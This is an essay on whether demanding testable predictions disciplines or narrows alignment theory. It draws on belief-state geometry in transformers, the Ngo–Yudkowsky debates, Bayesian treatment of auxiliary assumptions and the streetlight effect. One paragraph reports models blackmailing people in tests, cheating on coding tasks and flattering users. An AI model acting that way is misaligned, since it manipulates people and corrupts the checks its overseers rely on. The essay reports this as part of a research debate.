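belief = starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief given only that symbol − starting belief)

For the two-state machine, the probability of state A starts at 50%. The most recent symbol adds 15 percentage points if it is a 0 and subtracts 22.5 if it is a 1. A symbol one step further back has only 0.6 times the effect, because the machine may have switched states since.

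| Last two symbols | Ideal belief in A | Sum of separate contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| 1, 0 | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| 0, 1 | 32.6% | 36.5% |
| 1, 1 | 23.1% | 14.0% |

After a long run of 1s, the sum falls to about −6%, which can't be a probability. In the trained networks, the second stage corrected this by bending the intermediate fractal into the ideal one. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a formula for that step. Their formula for the intermediate fractal worked well for processes whose symbols were moderately informative, and gradually less well for others.

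In Mess3, a symbol's influence should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with every step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. At x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a symbol three steps back has about 17% of its original influence. The researchers had seen attention fade at about this rate before they built the rate into their equations, so this match wasn't a prediction. But the equations then implied how the network's internal vectors for each symbol should relate to the network's attention weights, and the measurements agreed except for the sizes of two vectors.

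The equations also have a consequence that would be hard to guess, which is that one attention head isn't enough when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, because the state changes so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later and for it again a step after that. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't do the calculation. Networks with one head did predict worse on these processes and captured the belief states incompletely, while networks with two heads reached the predicted solution. Someone who knew only that the networks were good predictors couldn't have worked out when a second head was necessary.

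### Eleven dimensions

The 2024 paper acknowledged that for a board game or natural language, a belief over all the hidden states would need more dimensions than a transformer has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) proposed that a network could avoid this problem if the world consists of separate parts, by keeping a small belief about each part instead of one huge belief about every combination.

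The experiment used a process with five independent parts, each with a belief that varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs need 10 dimensions, while a single joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1, or 242. Both predict equally well, so the theory of ideal prediction doesn't determine which one the network will use. The network saw only 432 different tokens, each standing for a combination of outputs from the five parts.

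After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The result was similar in a network with 480 activations per position, more than enough to represent the joint belief.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps and expanded into more only later. This doesn't follow from ideal prediction, so Shai and Riechers's group added to the framework the hypothesis that transformers tend to divide the world into parts even when doing so makes them somewhat less accurate. Another paper, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), extends the theory to several agents that exchange information.

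An independent replication raises doubts about whether training leads to the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the 2024 team had, and the beliefs became steadily easier to recover. He trained one of them for a hundred times as long, and the error eventually rose again. He suggested that the network had passed close to the ideal on its way to a slightly different arrangement that a finite transformer can express. He came up with this explanation after seeing the error rise, but it implied that the error would level off, which it then began to do. A simplified version of his model didn't match the numbers.

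### Would any good predictor pass?

A sceptic can object that any good predictor must contain this information in some form, much as the theorems about world models imply for capable agents. If so, recovering the beliefs shows only that the network predicts well.

A linear map can recover beliefs from something that has learned nothing, so a good linear fit may not show that a network has learned them. In the two-state example, the network can be replaced with a list of the last two symbols. The best weighted sum of those two symbols comes within about two and a half percentage points of the ideal belief in all four cases, with an R² of 0.98.

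*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports this problem in real transformers. Its 15 trained networks predicted almost as well as possible, and a linear map recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.93 on easy processes and 0.78 on hard ones. But the trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones, and a record of the last four symbols did as well or better. On Mess3, training did improve the fit, as both the 2024 team and Farrugia-Roberts found. Even so, a high R² isn't impressive until someone has compared it with these baselines. The objection is weaker against the predictions about the second attention head and the number of dimensions, because a network could predict well without bearing them out.

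Recovering a belief also doesn't show that the network uses it. The 2024 team didn't test this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reuses their network to check whether editing a recovered belief changes the output as it should. It warns that regression without a penalty on large weights favours features that fail this check.

### Models trained on ordinary text

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a small process whose hidden states they could write down. Nobody can do that for English. Any stream of text has some hidden-state description if it can have infinitely many states, but that doesn't give anyone a shape to look for.

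*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the artificial processes but used ordinary language models. Andrew Jun Lee worked on the project as part of MATS. The team gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed, so the models had to work out each process from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

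They also calculated how much of each belief someone could recover from the true next-letter probabilities alone. The activations usually contained more, and the surplus was larger for the processes where the theory implied it should be. This is better evidence than the high R² values, since activations from prompts with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly good fits. When the researchers edited in a different belief over the last ten letters, the models' predictions changed to match it. But changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, which may have caused the effect. They had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

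In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. The process that generates such text isn't known, so he searched for groups of features whose activations filled a triangle or a similar shape. Of 13 candidate groups, five predicted the next word better than any of their individual features in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also did well at steering the model, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Its corners seemed to represent first, second and third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and the theory had not predicted that this triangle would exist.

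*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) is a compromise between the two approaches. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged it in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed now and then, always to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a new transformer on the documents and recovered its beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the directions, and only a little from having learned the ring.

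A separate test distinguished the two networks more clearly. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only text from before the first change, and checked how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. In the first network, the true order fitted best, though the circle explained only 38% of the variation among the averages. In the second, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle.

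## Whether the demand disciplines theory or narrows it

Computational mechanics implies a definite shape for small artificial processes, but not for ordinary text. A mentor could conclude that new theorists should start where their framework has definite consequences. A critic could answer that theorists who start there will keep studying three-state toy processes after they have forgotten why they cared about the framework.

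### Asking expected utility theory for a prediction

The case for the demand starts from the premise that we learn nothing from a framework compatible with every result. Richard Ngo pressed this point in a long written conversation in 2021, when he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, partly because he thinks very capable minds will behave roughly as the theory describes. Such a mind gives each outcome a value, multiplies the value by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total.

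Yudkowsky said the theory had made few new predictions, because common sense had usually reached the same conclusions first. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Anyone who hears this prediction will say they already knew it, but it still supports evolutionary psychology, because organisms could have evolved to want something unrelated to reproduction, such as rolling down hills. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, and that people who refuse to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it.

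Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions more worrying. People often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and advance predictions are the best protection he knows of against this. He was also surprised that a theory with such strong implications for future AI yielded no new predictions that we could check today.

Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory. But his examples, such as people wanting some things more than others, would be just as likely under almost any theory of minds. The precise version of expected utility theory makes riskier predictions. For example, if an agent prefers a 50% chance of A to getting B for certain, it must value A more than twice as much as B, so it should also prefer a 25% chance of A to a 50% chance of B. Economists have known since the 1950s that people often break rules of this kind.

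Yudkowsky did predict that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will weigh outcomes and probabilities in this way, but he qualified the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly". If a mentee found an AI agent breaking the rule about A and B, nobody could say whether Yudkowsky had been wrong.

Wentworth, who had more sympathy for Yudkowsky's side, responded to the exchange with a prediction about bacteria. Many bacteria can turn one chemical into another and back, and doing both at once would waste energy. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, we should be able to assign a value to every chemical such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Wentworth hadn't seen any data on this. He expected most exceptions to reveal something useful the cell was doing that nobody had noticed, but said that an exception without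 such an explanation would count heavily against the theory.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher version of Ngo's complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and have an interest in the outcome because their critics say its work will destroy the world. They think a theory of how training shapes motives should have testable consequences for systems that come before superintelligence, and they don't ask for evidence from superintelligence itself, which doesn't exist.

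In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite as evidence that models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users. They say this is just what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors answer that people do all these things too, so the list fits "human drives" better. But their answer has the same weakness they complain about, because a model trained on human writing will rarely misbehave in a way that no person ever has, so the human-drives theory could fit nearly any example. Neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

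On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended the book's approach by arguing that many arguments about AI risk are logical, and that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter thought it silly to answer such an argument by pointing to a lack of empirical evidence. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but some of these premises, about what training produces, are empirical. The commenter's own example, that humans stopped maximising their number of children once they became capable enough, is also empirical.

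### Vague terms and untrained taste

A second premise is that theorists discover which of their terms are undefined when they try to derive a prediction. This happened to Ngo and Yudkowsky in a later conversation, when they looked for something they disagreed about. In the transcript, Ngo asked whether a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence could study an economics textbook for a month and then answer questions better than GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned economics from textbooks. He thought a fair test would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and learn to imitate them convincingly. Within about ten minutes, and without running any experiments, they found that Ngo was asking about correct answers and Yudkowsky about plausible-sounding ones.

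Ngo also made an advance prediction, that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". By 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems. This still doesn't settle whether Ngo was right, because he and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to recognise shallow thinking. (Yudkowsky also expected mathematics to need less depth than science does, so a success wouldn't have favoured either of them.)

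A theorist can find vague terms without an experiment, as Soares did when he asked what natural abstractions implied about windows. So a mentor can get much of the benefit by asking for the derivation and leaving the test until later. But people who invent their own examples tend to leave out the awkward details, and a mentee who has to make a prediction about a particular trained network can't choose its details.

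The third premise is that newcomers can't yet rely on taste to judge their own theories. Yudkowsky thinks real science passes "from real scientist mentor to real scientist student", and that good intuitions come from past successes and failures. A mentor could therefore lend a mentee some judgement, but in a field with few tested theories, the mentor may not have many successes or failures to draw on either. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky which AI capabilities he had predicted between 2008 and 2015, Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said his model didn't imply that he should know such things.

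Ngo later said he was asking what other people should believe when they can't inspect Yudkowsky's intuitions, and that he had no objection to Yudkowsky trusting them himself. Mentors and mentees face the same question about each other's frameworks.

### Which assumption failed?

Even if all three premises are true, a mentee may not be able to tell from a failed prediction what to give up. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment tests a theory together with every other assumption used to derive the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

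How much the theory suffers depends on how much the theorist trusted the rest. Suppose that the result is certain if both the theory and one auxiliary assumption are true, and has a 20% chance otherwise. The theorist is 50% confident in the theory, and has confidence a in the auxiliary assumption, whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is false, the prediction fails 80% of the time. If the theory is true, it can fail only when the assumption is false, so the chance of failure is (1 − a) × 80%. By Bayes' rule, a failure leaves the theory with a probability of

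(1 − a) / (2 − a)

| Confidence in the auxiliary assumption | Theory after a failure | Theory after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 80% | 17% | 81% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% |

In the last row, the result counts almost entirely against the theory, and confidence in the assumption falls only from 95% to about 90%. In the first row, it counts equally against both.

Most predictions about trained networks need several auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction can be weak evidence against the theory being tested. If there are five assumptions, each 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%. Even if a false theory's prediction would always fail, a failure lowers the theory's probability only from 50% to about 29%.

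This is a good reason to check the assumptions first. A team that doubts its modularity score can build networks with known modules and see whether the score detects them. Murfet's colleagues did something similar when they tested their estimates of the learning coefficient on networks for which Aoyagi had derived the exact values. A team can also test the theory repeatedly with different assumptions. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, three failures in a row lower the theory's probability from 50% to 33%, then 20%, then 11%.

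Theorists can also keep the theory and replace an assumption. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this was often reasonable, and proposed a way to tell when it isn't. He considered a research programme progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain the latest failure.

His standard fits two repairs to Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune about one degree away. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers supposed there was another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody found it, and general relativity later explained the orbit. The two repairs were equally reasonable at the time, and astronomers could find out which was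 right only by looking for the planets.

Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector passes this test because it implied which mazes the vector would work in, and the team confirmed this. The modularity team's repair after its failed replication also implied a new result, but the team hadn't tested it when they published. By contrast, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis allowed more results than the simple assumption it replaced, though it still ruled some out. Lakatos set no deadline for a repair to succeed. In a ten-week programme, a mentor could let a mentee keep a theory after a failed prediction as long as the mentee writes down what else the repair implies.

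### Gliders and the moon

Critics of the demand often start by assuming that alignment theory is about systems unlike today's. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth compares improving today's proxies for alignment to improving the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. An approximation might work well for one class of neural networks but fail for bacteria, or for whatever architecture comes next. He therefore wanted to resolve basic confusions about agency before improving any particular alignment scheme.

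*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* raises a related worry, that new researchers pay too much attention to large language models even though machine learning paradigms come and go. A critic replied that someone who could solve alignment for current systems would at least have had excellent practice for the next kind. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* goes further than the critic and doubts approaches led by proofs, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition.

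The record of deep learning is a weaker guide than it seems, because researchers who wanted lower loss could see at once whether a hack had worked, and alignment researchers often can't. But a general theory still needs tests, despite Wentworth's glider comparison. If a theory is supposed to describe what learners approach as they become more capable, it should imply a trend that can be tested. A mentee could predict that some deviation from the theory will shrink between a weak model and a strong one, as a critic of shard theory did for maze-solvers.

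Wentworth is less opposed to experiments than the comparison suggests. He writes that "if the theory doesn't work in practice, then we're still confused", and he expects most of the effort to go into making theory work in practice. In another comparison, he says that people who wanted to get from castles to skyscrapers should have spent their time loading single beams and columns under controlled conditions, with only an occasional test tower. Experiments on a small network can serve the same purpose as those beam tests if the theorist can say which part of the larger system the network represents.

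### Searching under the streetlight

The second argument against the demand is that mentees will choose questions they can answer with small models. People call this the streetlight effect, after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) claims that most of the field now works this way.

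He describes two imaginary newcomers who each get a few months in a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and finishes with some toy results. Bob and his funders feel that he is making progress.

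Funding only the newcomers who show early results can shift a field toward easy questions, even if everyone is honest and sensible and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between easy and hard questions, and after three months 80% of the first group and 10% of the second have results to show. If only those with results get further funding, 40 people working on easy questions and five working on hard ones remain. The share working on easy questions has then risen from half to 89%.

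Wentworth also thinks that when individual newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem and see nowhere to start, they turn to something easier and justify it afterwards. He suggests recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, because in his experience they do see where to start. He admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts, and he assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place.

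One reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems, and that Wentworth got some checkable facts wrong, including the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity without aiming at the hardest problem.

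Pure theorists can also choose problems because they are tractable rather than important, though this is easy to overlook. A theorist can choose an idealised agent because theorems about it are easy to prove, and a proof is as tangible a result as a plot. Alice's lack of output partly reflects a flaw in what the programme counted as output. If her mentor had asked what her best idea implied and recorded why every answer failed, she would have left something for the next person to use.

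Machine learning offers better evidence that convenient questions can dominate research. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, examine three popular puzzles. In *double descent*, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as researchers add parameters. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training data and only much later learns to handle new examples. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could do as well if trained alone. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these ideas had received 7,272 citations, and 149 papers at one 2024 conference mentioned at least one of the three ideas.

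Yet engineers seldom encounter these puzzles. Double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. Grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to find it in realistic settings failed. Nobody had a practical way to find lottery tickets before training. Jonathan Frankle, who co-introduced the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023, "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

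According to the paper, such puzzles are popular because they need little computing power or specialist knowledge and are simple enough to analyze mathematically. Much of this could also describe a junior theorist's project. Modular addition, which Bushnaq and Vaintrob both used as an example, is a similar small algorithmic task.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying the puzzles. Double descent made researchers reconsider the general belief that a model gets worse once it has too many parameters, and work on grokking uncovered a numerical instability in a common component of networks. They object to inventing a special explanation for each puzzle. As a parody, they show that the number of prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters tracks its performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. The fit is real, but there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.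 They want theories that make predictions beyond the setting they were developed in, and they recommend that researchers register predictions in advance. A mentor who wanted to keep a mentee from studying only what is easy to study could likewise require a second prediction, about a system the mentee didn't have in mind when developing the theory.

### Fixing a concept too early

A theorist has to define a concept before testing it, and may choose the wrong definition. *The Plan* describes the field as so confused that researchers don't know which questions to ask or what they can safely ignore. Ngo defends fundamental work more generally. He is trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents made up of smaller agents, and says he would do so even if he doubted it would help with alignment, because pursuing fundamental knowledge is usually good. He finds it rather silly to justify a scientific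 advance by reasoning backwards from an ambitious goal.

This sounds like a retreat from what he asked of Yudkowsky, but he says that a successful version of his theory will explain known oddities of language models and make new predictions about how AI systems behave. He doesn't say how long the theory may go without making any new predictions. It may be too early to demand them from a concept that is a month old.

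A mentee could treat the first definition as disposable, derive predictions from two rival definitions, and see whether they differ. This is good advice but hard to follow, because people build tools around a definition and others reuse the tools. Bushnaq and his teammates had wanted a definition based on information since 2022, but in 2024, almost twenty years after Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, he was still using the modularity score Q, though on a different kind of graph.

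### How would anyone notice?

If the demand narrows theory, we would expect mentees to change their research questions after the first experiment. A mentor could check by having each mentee write down their question beforehand and comparing it with the one they are working on at the end. A change alone wouldn't show narrowing, since people are supposed to learn from experiments. The change would be more suspicious if the new question suited the available tools, the mentee couldn't explain how answering it would bear on the old question, and nobody went back to the old question.

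By these standards the modularity research is a mixed case. The researchers had good reason to find a reliable way to detect modules before asking what produces them, but two years later they still hadn't answered that second question. The maze project is a clearer candidate for narrowing. It began with a theory of how agents acquire values, and its most successful product was a technique for steering models that works whether or not the theory is true. Turner considers this a success, and the technique may well be more useful than learning whether shard theory is correct would have been. Wentworth, by contrast, went back to theory when his program for finding abstractions failed.

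No junior theorist seems to have written publicly that a mentor's demand for predictions made them give up a better question. The closest account is *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment work at AI companies by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. Around 2018, several people proposed ways to supervise AI systems on work too hard for humans to judge. According to the retrospective, whatever merit these ideas had was "immediately decoupled from the engineering work" their inventors went on to do. The inventors trained models on people's ratings of their outputs, which made the models more useful and eventually contributed to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano's theoretical case had relied on imitation of humans being safe, but the papers added training on ratings because it improved performance.

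This does describe theorists who drifted toward what they could build. But the writer is describing other people, mostly established researchers at a company that wanted better models. Nobody in the story asks what the theory predicts about the experiments. If someone had, the gap between the theory and the experiments might have been obvious much sooner.

The lack of testimony is also weak evidence that narrowing doesn't happen. In the example of the 100 newcomers, the 45 who remained had not narrowed their own research, so they would have nothing to report, and the people with the relevant experience had left. A programme could learn more by following up with the mentees who dropped out of theory, or by asking for predictions from only half of a cohort and comparing the questions that the two halves pursue a year later.

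### When tests become cheap

AI systems are quickly reducing the work that experiments require. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked too low. A team like the modularity group of 2022, with ten experiments and one person to code them, could now give much of the coding to AI agents.

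This lets mentees fit more experiments into ten weeks, which weakens the worry that they will choose whatever fits. They can also test a prediction on a range of models, including stronger ones closer to the systems their theories are about. But easier coding doesn't help a theorist who lacks a definition or a measurement. Ten experiments scored with an unreliable measure of modularity would still have been hard to interpret.

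Proofs are getting easier to produce too. Around July, after news of the theorems, the same author decided that AI had overturned another of the January forecasts, which said that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. On inspection, the author found the case less clear than it had seemed. As proofs get easier, the temptation to choose questions because they are easy to answer will grow in theory as well as in experiments. If AI can prove theorems about an idealised agent on request, a mentee can spend a whole programme producing correct results that have no bearing on trained networks.

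Quick tests also make it easier for theorists to fool themselves. Suppose a framework is false, but each way of mapping it onto a network has a 20% chance of producing the predicted result. A mentee who had time to test only one mapping would usually fail. If agents test ten independent mappings overnight, the chance of at least one success is 89%. Even if a true framework were certain to succeed at least once in ten, finding a success would raise someone's confidence in the framework from 50% to only about 53%. If the mentee had named one mapping in advance, and a true framework had a 95% chance of succeeding with it, a success would have raised that confidence to 83%. As experiments get faster, it matters more that the mentee chooses the mapping before the agents start and reports every mapping tried.
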